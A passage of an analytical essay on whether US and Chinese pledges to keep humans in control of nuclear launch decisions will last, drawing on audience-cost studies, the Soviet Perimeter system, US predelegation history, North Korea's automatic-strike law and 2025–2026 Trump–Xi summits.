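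One episode suggests that some governments saw the promise as more than empty words. In February 2023 the United States published a non-binding declaration on the responsible military use of AI, with a clause on human control of nuclear weapons taken from the allied text of 2022. By November American officials had removed the clause. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, said they did not want it to become a "stumbling block" for governments that might otherwise endorse the declaration. Some governments apparently objected to the clause even though it was non-binding, but Lawfare notes that it is unclear which ones, or why.

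China's refusal in 2023 is similarly hard to interpret. Lawfare suggests that "reactive devaluation", the tendency to value an offer less because an adversary made it, may have played a part. If so, China's silence is weak evidence of its plans for its own forces. A sceptic can answer that China was holding out for a better moment, and the dates fit both explanations.

### What each government wanted in 2024

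The American motives are better documented. Jake Sullivan told reporters that the agreement showed how the two countries could "manage risk in vital areas" even while competing, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step* (2024) reports that Biden wanted to use the meeting as a whole to stress stability during the handover to Trump and to cement gains made with Xi on issues such as counternarcotics and climate.

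Biden had nine weeks left in office, so it is natural to infer that he also wanted a result for its own sake. GZERO Media called the agreement a "big victory" for him. The wish for a parting success can help explain the timing and perhaps the modest wording. But it cannot explain why Washington wanted the promise in the first place, because American officials had been pursuing an agreement of this kind since at least June 2023, when Biden was still running for re-election.

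There is much less evidence about China's motives. The Chinese texts from Lima give no reason for accepting the sentence, and Sullivan declined to offer one. NHPR reports that Xi declared China ready to work with the new administration and attacked American export controls on advanced technology. This shows that Xi was already looking ahead to Biden's successor, but it doesn't explain why he thought the nuclear sentence was worth including.

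Most experts' explanations of China's conduct are therefore inferences. The one that best supports the sceptics' case is that China wanted to look responsible while refusing wider nuclear talks. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense in 2023 that China's diplomacy on military AI focused on "rivaling and counterbalancing" American efforts to set standards. Zhao added that China often resists endorsing "responsible" practices because it considers the term politically charged. This may be why China at first left the American sentence on responsible military AI out of its account of Lima. On this reading, the human control sentence let Beijing take a popular position without joining an American-led declaration.

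It also let Beijing do so while its arms control talks with Washington stayed suspended. *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024) offers some support for this part of the argument. It reports that by July 2024 Chinese officials were saying increasingly clearly that the two countries should stabilise their political relationship before taking on nuclear issues. If the officials meant this, China was postponing nuclear talks rather than rejecting them, and the Lima sentence was an exception that did not require China to disclose anything about its arsenal.

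The exception has not widened. Before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Chatham House expected China's arsenal to stay off the agenda, in *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026). It also warned that the talks could break down if Washington pressed too hard on its accusation that China had carried out secret nuclear tests, which China denies.

Another possible explanation is that China was frightened and meant what it promised. CEPA's *China, the US and Averting Nuclear Gotterdammerung* suggests that Russia's reckless talk of nuclear war had shaken Beijing, and treats the Lima agreement as a sign that China might now engage seriously on strategic arms. But the talks CEPA hoped for had not followed by the spring of 2026, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

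Sceptics could argue that "human control" is usefully ambiguous, like the "constructive relationship of strategic stability" that both governments announced at the Beijing summit. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, compared the two readouts and found that Washington mostly meant manageable competition and trade, while Beijing included respect for its "core interests", Taiwan above all. Liu called the outcome "a mutually useful ambiguity". In Liu's account, Trump wanted visible results before the midterm elections and Xi had longer-term aims, so a phrase that each could explain in his own way suited both.

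### How a tactical promise can bind later

Even if the sceptics are right about the motives, the promise is not necessarily worthless, because governments can be held to things they said for advantage, as the superpowers were after joining disarmament talks. The signalling model helps to show how. A penalty for breaking a promise discourages insincere states from promising if their leaders foresee it, and if it appears only later, it can still discourage them from breaking the promise.

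In the example of the hundred states, all of them promise because promising requires no sacrifice, so an observer still puts the chance that any one of them is sincere at 60%. Over the next few years, other governments begin to rely on the pledge and officers write it into their procedures, until thirty of the forty insincere states decide that breaking it is no longer worth the trouble. Ninety states now keep the promise, though still only sixty are sincere. An outsider who wants to know whether humans will stay in control should care more about how many states will keep the promise than about how many are sincere.

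Repeating a reassurance can also help. Patell and Guest regard diplomatic statements as noisy but not worthless evidence, and they think continuing contact partly offsets changes in a state's intentions because each new reassurance reflects the current leaders. But someone still has to penalize a leader who later breaks the pledge, and political scientists have mostly looked to the leader's own citizens to do so.

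### The evidence on audience costs

An audience cost is the domestic political damage a leader suffers for breaking a commitment made abroad. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, produced the first direct evidence of these costs, using experiments inside public opinion surveys. Citizens disapproved of leaders who made a threat and then backed down, apparently out of concern for the reputation of the country or its leader. The disapproval grew with the level of escalation and was clearest among politically active people.

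An audience cost works as a signal only if the other side knows about it. John F. Kennedy's televised speech during the Cuban missile crisis is one of the theory's founding examples, but historical research suggests that Nikita Khrushchev paid little attention to American domestic politics. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) therefore tested how the threatened side sees these costs. The study asked 1,404 Americans about an imaginary country in dispute with the United States over a military base. In some versions the country's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, and in others the leader made no threat.

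The American respondents expected the empty threat to lower the leader's approval at home by 28.6 percentage points. They expected a similar drop for an elected leader (27.1 points) and a dictator (30.0 points). If officials think as these respondents did, an authoritarian government can commit itself about as convincingly as a democratic one. However, the respondents were ordinary citizens guessing about a foreign public.

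Surveys inside China suggest the guess is not absurd. In *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime*, Li and Chen (2021) surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults and found substantial disapproval when the government failed to act on its threats and commitments. As in Tomz's work, people worried about the country's reputation. They were also willing to voice their discontent through various channels.

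Other research shows how a Chinese leader might avoid public disapproval for breaking a promise. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* found that Chinese respondents disapproved more of inaction when it followed an explicit threat to use force, but approved of vague threats that came to nothing. If the same is true of promises, the vagueness of the Lima sentence protects Xi. *Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston 2017) used a hypothetical conflict with Japan and found that leaders might calm a belligerent public by invoking China's peaceful identity, accepting UN mediation or stressing the economic costs of war.

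Most of this evidence is about threats and doesn't fit the human control pledge well. Leaders break a threat by doing less than they promised, but they would break this pledge by giving software more power over nuclear weapons. The best-known Chinese mechanism also serves to show toughness. In *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, Weiss (2013) argues that authoritarian leaders can send a credible signal by allowing nationalist protests, because protests are risky and politically damaging to repress. Crowds in Beijing seem unlikely to protest to keep an officer in the launch chain.

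Results on broken promises of restraint are fewer and more mixed. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment from which Makito Takei concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible, but they doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to gain. In the closest study on China, *Reducing Audience Costs from Backing Down or Backing In*, Han and Fu designed an experiment on leaders who escalate a territorial dispute after pledging restraint. They expect the public to disapprove, but their conference abstract reports no results.

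Even a clear result from Han and Fu would be hard to extend to nuclear command. Citizens can see a territorial clash but not what software does in a warning centre, and the Chinese government has a great deal of control over what its citizens read about it. The domestic penalty for breaking the pledge is probably close to zero in China as long as the breach stays secret, and not much higher in the United States. If a breach came out, the leader would still have excuses, such as a "betrayal of trust" by the other side, which Han and Fu test because it is common in Chinese diplomacy. Either government could say that its rival had automated first, and its citizens could not tell whether that was true because there is no agreed way to check.

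## The case that self-interest, and not the promise, decides

No government is known to let a machine launch nuclear weapons by itself. If citizens are unlikely to punish a leader for breaking the human control pledge, the simplest explanation is that leaders want to keep the decision for themselves. On this view, the pledge records a preference they already had and will last only as long as that preference does. Even if Biden and Xi were sincere in Lima, a later leader with a strong enough reason to automate the decision would do so.

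### Why leaders want to keep control

Accidental war is the most obvious worry. In January 1963, three months after the Cuban missile crisis, Robert McNamara told other American officials that a commander might mistake an accidental nuclear explosion for an all-out attack. He concluded that only the president should decide to launch in response, according to *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive. Machines could also launch by mistake, and a launch can't be undone. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, point out that engineers have very little real data on nuclear war with which to train a launch system. They also recall the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes before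 the market recovered.

Leaders also fear for their own authority. *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), published by the North Korea analysis website 38 North, compares ways Kim Jong Un could let others launch the country's nuclear weapons if he were unable to give the order. Naming a successor might create a rival, and giving generals authority in advance would mean admitting that others were as fit as he was to make the decision. Kim has also replaced senior commanders far more often than his father and grandfather did, which suggests he doesn't trust them much.

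This second fear does not always keep humans in control. A machine cannot plot a coup, so a leader who distrusts the generals and expects an attack might prefer automation to delegating authority to them.

The prospect of a decapitation strike could overcome both fears. Such a strike is meant to kill the leadership before it can order retaliation. If only one person can give the order, killing that person may prevent the country from retaliating, so very tight control makes an attack more tempting. The Soviet Union, the United States and North Korea have all made plans to loosen control because of this danger.

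### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union came closest to automating retaliation. Its Perimeter system, nicknamed the Dead Hand, was designed to launch Soviet missiles after a nuclear attack had killed the Kremlin leadership. The system was "partially automatic" and went on combat duty in 1985, according to a column in West Hawaii Today (2012) about Valery Yarynich, the colonel who got the troubled project to work.

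Someone first had to switch on the Soviet Dead Hand system. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, a network of radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors then watched for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If the sensors detected one, the system checked whether it still had a link to the leadership. According to HFUnderground's wiki page *Dead Hand System*, if the link was working and there were no further signs of attack for 15 minutes to an hour, the system shut down on the assumption that officials were alive to give orders. If the link was dead, the system passed launch authority to the officers on duty in a protected bunker.

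Once those officers acted, the process would become automatic again. Beudot explains in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* that command missiles would climb some thirty miles and broadcast launch codes to the surviving intercontinental missiles, which could launch even if their own crews were dead.

Soviet planners automated much of the warning and the launch but kept a human between the two. Perimeter would satisfy a literal reading of the Lima sentence, because a person decides, but that person would be a duty officer in a bunker who knew little beyond what the sensors had reported. Perimeter would be much harder to reconcile with the allied wording of 2022, which also covers warning and launch.

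Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has said that Perimeter works and has been improved, according to *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019). A working Perimeter might be one reason Moscow has never made the pledge, though this is only a guess.

Perimeter may also have protected human judgement in one respect. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a passage from *Wired* in which Yarynich and another Russian source, Zheleznyakov, say the system was meant to stop Soviet leaders from launching too early in a crisis. A leader who expects to die within minutes has a strong reason to launch on an uncertain warning. If retaliation will follow anyway, the leader can wait to see whether the warning is false.

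### Eisenhower's advance delegation

American presidents also gave up some of their control, though to officers rather than machines, a practice officials called predelegation. In late 1956 Dwight Eisenhower allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. By the end of 1959 he had approved instructions under which the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic could use nuclear weapons in an emergency without asking him.

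The instructions had limits. Under one provision, Strategic Air Command could act only if a nuclear attack on the United States had occurred, "as authenticated through prescribed procedures", and its commander could not reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* reproduces this text, though large parts are still secret. According to the National Security Archive, commanders could fire without consultation at incoming bombers or at submarines about to launch missiles. In other cases they had to make every effort to consult the president. If Soviet forces attacked Americans overseas and a commander could not reach the president, he could use nuclear weapons on those forces, but not on Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack.

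Eisenhower disliked the risk of authorizing commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. He repeatedly tightened the drafts of the instructions and objected that giving authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out" (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that nobody else had seen them. Yet Eisenhower accepted that a fast response might require more delegation, and the final text let the commander in Europe answer an overwhelming conventional attack with nuclear weapons.

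His successors kept predelegation despite sharing his reservations. McGeorge Bundy, a White House aide, warned John F. Kennedy in January 1961 that a subordinate who could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy let the instructions stand, and they were in force during the Cuban missile crisis. McNamara came to think that predelegation was against American interests, but in March 1964 he still recommended that Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version. According to research by Bruce Blair of Brookings, cited by the National Security Archive, the practice lasted at least into the late 1980s. In 1998 the White House would not discuss predelegation, but other sources told reporters that some elements still existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*.

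None of this would break the human control pledge, since the general making the decision is human. But it gives reason to doubt what leaders say about nuclear command. During the 1964 election campaign, Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater, spoke publicly about predelegation. Johnson denied that any such authority existed, although he had approved the updated instructions that March. The National Security Archive recounts that Bundy advised Johnson in September to make a statement, in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but that Johnson never corrected the record. Scholars began to write about the instructions only in the early 1980s.

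### North Korea's "automatic" strike

North Korea is the most useful current case, because it has promised nothing about human control and has good reason to fear for its leader. A law of September 2022 gave Kim sole authority over nuclear weapons and provided that if an attack endangered the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, interprets this as an attempt to deter a decapitation strike by showing that killing the leader would not neutralise the weapons.

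"Automatically" probably refers to the actions of officials rather than a computer. 38 North notes that the same law has a command body, whose members Kim appoints, to assist him from the decision through to its execution. It thinks the most likely arrangement is an order that Kim prepares beforehand and that surviving officials pass on without reviewing. Humans would then be in the loop, but only to pass on the order, not to consider whether to launch.

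Cole (2026) reports in *North Korea drops new constitution* that a constitutional revision in March 2026, which Pyongyang put online only in November, strengthened Kim's authority over the nuclear forces. The new Article 89 also lets him delegate their use, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture*.

Analysts disagree about how much this changed. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says it is highly probable that the clause only made existing war plans public, and traces delegated authority back to the 2022 law. In 2022, analysis on the same website had found nothing in that law to suggest that Kim meant to pass launch authority to a successor. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 26, 2026* (2026), by contrast, repeated an assessment that North Korea was moving towards a more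 delegated system.

Andrei Lankov, a historian at Kookmin University in Seoul, said of the changes, "Iran was the wake-up call." The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* reports that American and Israeli strikes had just killed most of Iran's leaders. The automatic clause predates the strikes, so Kim was already afraid, but the strikes must have made him more afraid.

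### The American proposal of 2019

The Soviet and American arrangements left the decision after a warning to a person. In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin, argued that the United States might have to give up that human decision. Soviet bombers had needed hours to reach America, land-based missiles about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six minutes. They feared that a president could not take in the warning, make a considered choice and transmit the order in that time.

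They considered three alternatives and found drawbacks in each. The United States could build forces able to survive a first strike, for instance by moving its land-based missiles onto roads and railways, but many Americans would die before it responded. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, but they thought this contrary to American values. Or it could station fast weapons near its rivals, so that its rivals also had only minutes to respond and might agree to negotiate, but a single government's refusal would make the negotiations fail.

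Their fourth option was an AI system. The president would decide ahead of time which response suited which kind of attack. The software would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. They acknowledged that this went well beyond Perimeter, because the system would act on its own assessment of the threat, and that AI was "no panacea". Whichever remedy Washington chose, they wrote, their main concern was that leaders had less and less time to decide. In *Strangelove redux*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Field (2019) described the idea more harshly, as giving AI control over the launch button.

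O'Brien (2019) published the fullest criticism a month later in *Whither Skynet?*, which argued that the danger was exaggerated. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary intercontinental missile but slower over a long flight, so it gives leaders more warning. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports, but it cannot reach Strategic Command's inland headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real problem, but they have been one for decades.

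O'Brien also doubted that the machine would work. He expected an adversary to feed American sensors misleading data before a crisis and attack them once fighting began. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the software that mastered the board game Go, and O'Brien replied that Go players always know where the pieces are. He argued that there were cheaper ways to make sure someone could order retaliation, such as mobile command posts, an Air Force One that can refuel in flight, or letters of last resort, which are written instructions that submarine captains open if their government is gone.

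Few experts have sided with Lowther and McGiffin. Schwartz and Horowitz observe that very few scholars advocate automating nuclear use, and three years after the proposal the Pentagon made keeping a human in the loop part of its written policy. But the proposal was serious, and it was based on the same fear that produced Perimeter.

### When fear of a first strike wins

A simple comparison with invented numbers shows how these fears trade off. Let *q* be the chance that an enemy attempts a disarming strike in a given year, *d* the chance that such a strike kills the leaders before they can order retaliation, and *V* the value they place on retaliating anyway, mainly because the prospect of it deters attack. Let *f* be the chance that an automated system launches by mistake in the same year, and *L* the loss if it does. A state that considers nothing else will automate if

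*q* × *d* × *V* > *f* × *L*

Suppose *V* is 1 and *L* is 10, so a false launch is ten times as bad as retaliation is valuable.

| Situation | *q* | *d* | *f* | *q* × *d* × *V* | *f* × *L* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | Keep humans |
| Crisis | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.001 | Automate |
| Crisis, leaders harder to kill | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | Keep humans |
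| Crisis, machine makes more errors | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 | Keep humans |

Only *q* changes between calm and crisis, rising from one chance in a thousand to one in a hundred, which is enough to reverse the choice. The choice switches at 0.002, or one chance in 500. O'Brien's command posts and refuelling aircraft correspond to the third row, because they lower *d*. The fourth row reflects his point about corrupted data. If the crisis that makes an attack more likely also makes the machine less reliable, fear alone may not justify automation. However, leaders act on their own guesses about these values, and they may guess badly when frightened.

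Good behaviour in calm times is therefore weak evidence of how a state would behave in a crisis. A state in the first row keeps humans in control whether or not it has promised to. Ten calm years would show that its leaders thought the danger was below their threshold, but not what they would do if the danger rose above it.

The promise can still make a difference near the threshold. Suppose breaking it carries an expected penalty of 0.002, from angry allies or a rival's response. The state now automates only if the left side exceeds 0.003, which raises the threshold for *q* from 0.002 to 0.006. The promise stops the state from automating when *q* is between those two values, but not when *q* is 0.01. A norm could also affect *L* by making leaders regard a machine's mistake as more shameful than a general's, so self-interest and norms are not entirely separate explanations.

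The comparison makes the reversal look quicker than it would be. No government could build a launch system in a week, so a sudden crisis matters most where the system already exists and leaders only have to switch it on, as with Perimeter. Elsewhere, the danger is a long period of worsening relations, which would give a government time to build one.

The historical cases also suggest that leaders give up their own control well before they give up human control altogether. Moscow relied on duty officers and Washington on senior commanders, and Pyongyang apparently relies on officials carrying out a prepared order. All three arrangements could pass as human control under a loosely worded pledge. If self-interest does erode the promise, leaders seem more likely to delegate in this way than to let a machine decide everything.

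### When the promise could enforce itself

Defenders of the pledge can accept most of this and still argue that the promise helps, because a state may fear that its rival has already automated. A rival with an automated system could launch suddenly, by design or by mistake, and leave little time to respond. That would give the state a reason to automate too, and the rival would then have more to fear. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that adopting such systems could make this kind of security dilemma more likely, where steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe.

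The same state, with its threshold at 0.002, might put *q* at 0.001 if its rival keeps humans in control and at 0.003 if the rival has automated. If it thinks the rival is 60% likely to have automated, its estimate of *q* is 0.0022, and it automates. If a pledge lowers that likelihood to 40%, the estimate falls to 0.0018, and it keeps humans in control. When both states are in this position, each is better off keeping humans in control as long as it expects the other to do the same. Neither then needs a court or sanctions to make it keep its promise.

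This works only under fairly narrow conditions. Fear of the rival's automation has to be a major reason for automating, and the other dangers have to be modest. If *q* were 0.01 for other reasons, reassurance about software would change nothing. The pledge also has to be credible enough to shift the estimate, although each side can hardly see what the other has automated. Retaliation cannot deter a mistake, so a state that fears only its rival's false launches gains little by automating in return.

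The argument fails if a state can benefit by automating unilaterally. Schwartz and Horowitz tested one way this could happen. In September 2023 they asked 800 British citizens to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear launch if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against its troops. Some respondents read that Vladimir Putin would make the final decision, and others read that a computer would. The second group put the chance of a nuclear launch 12.3 percentage points higher and was also more likely to strongly oppose defying the threat (20% against 10.9%).

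The advantage was less consistent across two later studies, one of about 1,060 citizens and one of 117 members of Parliament, in which the researchers no longer told respondents that the computer would make the final decision. Still, if automated threats frighten opponents into giving way, the two rivals are in a game of chicken, and each would like to be the one that can no longer back down. A promise to keep humans in control does not enforce itself. But an automated threat works only if the other side knows about it, so a government would have to break its promise in public.

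The self-enforcing argument fits the United States and China better than it fits North Korea. Kim's main fear is a strike on the leadership, and a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons does nothing to reduce it. A promise not to target leaders would address that fear more directly. Lowther and McGiffin recall that after Washington learned of Perimeter, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership. But Pyongyang would have little reason to believe such a promise after what happened in Iran.

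## Whether the promises survive a change of leader

Biden made the pledge with Xi in Lima in November and left office in January. Keeping the American half is now up to Donald Trump, who had no part in making it and has reversed many of Biden's policies. Because Xi is still in power, the change of president in Washington is the best available test of whether the pledge commits the two countries or only the two leaders who made it.

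Trump has met Xi four times since returning to office in January 2025, in Busan that October and in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026. As far as the published accounts show, neither government repeated the Lima sentence after any of these meetings. They did return to nuclear weapons and to human control, but separately.

### Busan, Beijing and Washington

The 2025 Busan meeting was mainly about trade, and CNAS noted that the two leaders did not discuss AI in depth. Nuclear weapons were in the news that week because Trump had told the Pentagon to start testing them again, on the same terms as China and Russia (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*).

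Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Chatham House suggested that he and Xi reaffirm the 2024 statement, which it called helpful mostly because it showed that major powers could agree on the subject at all. It also proposed that either side share its analysis of specific AI systems and their risks, so that the other could comment or correct mistakes. There is no public sign that the leaders took up either idea.

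China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, briefed reporters on 15 May, after the two presidents had spent nearly nine hours together. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026) covers Taiwan, trade, Iran, Ukraine and student exchanges, but not AI or either country's nuclear weapons. Four days later, a ministry spokesperson answering a question said the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Wang apparently had not thought AI worth including in his long list of results.

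The American accounts differed in emphasis. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit*. Such a protocol would restrict third parties and leave both governments free to use AI in their own forces. Trump also said he had discussed arms control, as Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* reported. He told Fox News that he was holding back a large arms sale to Taiwan, which he called "a very good negotiating chip". China had blamed such sales when it ended nuclear risk talks in July 2024, so the delay at least weakened its stated reason for not talking.

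On 15 September, the week before Xi came to Washington, two Democrats in Congress, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey, tried to get the nuclear promise back on the agenda. In a letter to Trump, they asked him to obtain a commitment directly from Xi to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. "AI should never launch a nuclear weapon by itself," they wrote, as quoted in The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026).

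Xi had accepted the Lima sentence less than two years earlier, so Lieu and Markey were in effect asking for a renewal. They may have wanted Trump's name on the promise, or wording that mentioned AI, which the Lima sentence does not. Either way, the request was easy to grant. Lieu and Markey argued that American policy already followed the principle, so Trump would have conceded nothing by asking Xi for the same commitment.

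At the summit on 24 September, the two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a communication channel for incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Yonhap's summary of the fact sheet includes details such as coal imports, but nothing on AI and nuclear weapons.

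Nothing followed the two governments' first talks on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, so Trump's officials started a new dialogue under a new name. Even if a promise survives a change of president, the two sides can lose years of the routine contact in which officials would work out what the promise means.

The new name could also lead a later official to interpret a promise more narrowly. Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", and the White House said Xi had agreed to use the term. Trump's officials seem to use it for AI in general, but researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human. Under the researchers' definition, a promise about SI would not cover software that sorts radar tracks in a warning centre.

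### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the same yearly summit of Pacific economies that had brought Biden and Xi to Lima. Bessent gave the fullest account of their agreement on military AI in a television interview the next day. He said both leaders had agreed that a person should always be "involved" when SI makes military decisions, and that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview he said that no major military operation should start without a human involved.

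A nuclear strike is a major military action, so Bessent's version covers it without naming it. It also covers large conventional attacks, which the Lima sentence does not. But it is weaker on the human role. The two sides promised in Lima that humans would control the decision, whereas in Bessent's first formulation the machine decides and a human is only "involved", a word as loose as "involvement" was in the allied paper of 2022. It may be unfair to read an off-the-cuff television remark this closely, but there is little else to read.

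The White House appears not to have published its own account of the Trump-Xi meeting. Trump told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the wider summit the same day, Trump opposed global rules that might stifle AI. The American evidence for a military agreement therefore comes from one cabinet member, whose department has no role in commanding nuclear forces.

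China did publish a readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), in which Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The readout does not mention military decisions or nuclear weapons. It presents human control as something Xi called for, and an action plan for the relationship as something the two sides agreed. After Lima, a Chinese spokesperson had listed the nuclear sentence among the leaders' common understandings. No Chinese official appears to have confirmed or denied Bessent's account.

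Xinhua's Chinese-language version has the same sentence on human control. It uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence when reporting Xi's words and "super intelligence" only when reporting Trump's. Beijing had not changed its own vocabulary two months after September, whatever the White House believed Xi had agreed to then.

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for a three-way meeting, after which they addressed nuclear weapons in a separate short declaration. Xinhua published it as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), and the White House published it as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The three presidents reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but did not mention AI. The declaration sets no date for the dialogue, and Putin said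 afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

| Statement | Who vouches for it | Nuclear weapons | AI | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima sentence, 2024 | Both governments | Named | Implied by the surrounding paragraph | Control of the decision |
| Bessent's account, 2026 | US treasury secretary | Implied | Named, as "SI" | Involvement |
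| Xi's remark, 2026 | Chinese government | Not mentioned | Named | Control of AI in general |
| Three-way declaration, 2026 | US, Chinese and Russian governments | Named | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The three Shenzhen statements together contain every element of the Lima sentence, but none contains all of them. Trump and Xi could have combined them without making a new concession, and Putin's presence gave them an unusual chance to ask Russia to join.

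The declaration is evidence that Trump's dislike of Biden did not cause the omission, because in it Trump reaffirmed a principle Biden had endorsed, that a nuclear war must never be fought. As Croucher notes, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on this in 1985, and Biden repeated it in the five-power statement of January 2022. Trump may have been more willing to reaffirm the words because they were originally Reagan's. The Lima sentence may also have been left out because nobody raised it, or because officials on both sides thought the matter settled.

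The 1985 sentence is an encouraging precedent because leaders who shared almost nothing else have kept returning to it, even though it has no legal force. But a sentence can survive many changes of leader partly because it requires little of them. The precedent is also discouraging, because endorsing the sentence in 2022 did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine weeks later and hinting at nuclear use.

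Both sceptics and optimists can cite Bessent's interview. He counted the agreement on human involvement among the main achievements of a trip that Reuters judged to have produced few tangible victories, and Trump's party had just lost control of Congress. A government short of results has a reason to describe a vague conversation as an agreement. But Bessent's choice to highlight human control suggests that the administration considers the idea popular and does not think of it as Biden's.

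He also insisted that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", although the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips that same week. If both governments kept human control separate from their disputes over trade and technology, the promise would be more likely to last than the nuclear risk talks that China ended over Taiwan. They have not yet had to show that they can. In 2026 the two presidents exchanged state visits and kept a trade truce, so talk of human control suited the mood. Reaffirming the promise during a crisis would be much better evidence of a norm.

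### How much the silence reveals

Four summits have passed without the Lima sentence. How strongly this suggests that the new administration does not accept the promise depends on how often a government repeats a promise it still accepts. Suppose an observer thought in January 2025 that there was an 80% chance that the administration accepted it. Suppose also that an administration that accepted the promise would have a 30% chance of repeating it at any one summit, and one that did not would have a 5% chance of repeating it for show. After four summits without a repetition, the observer's estimate falls to 54%. If an administration that accepts the promise has only a 10% chance of repeating it at each summit, the estimate falls only to 76%.

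The second case seems closer to the truth, because governments often go years without repeating such sentences, as they did with the 1985 one. The calculation also treats the four summits as independent, although much the same officials prepared all of them. If they omitted the sentence from the first text out of habit, they probably omitted it from the others for the same reason. Bessent's account, though loose, should move the estimate back up a little.

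Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the Miami summit of the G20 group of large economies. AsiaOne expects them to deal with tariff cuts and the trade truce there. They could also renew the nuclear pledge with one added sentence.

### What holds the American promise in place

The American half of the promise rests on American law and policy as well as on what Trump says to Xi. In December 2024, about five weeks after Lima, the United States enacted its defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year, the annual law that sets defence policy. Lieu's office says Lieu and Markey wrote Section 1638 of that act. According to their letter, it provides that the use of AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards" or the principle of a human in the loop in the employment of nuclear weapons.

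"Employment" can cover carrying out an order as well as deciding to give one, so the American provision is closer to the allied wording of 2022 than to the Lima sentence. The provision stayed in force when Biden left office, without any action by Trump. To remove it, a president would have to persuade Congress, which Trump's party will no longer control from January 2027.

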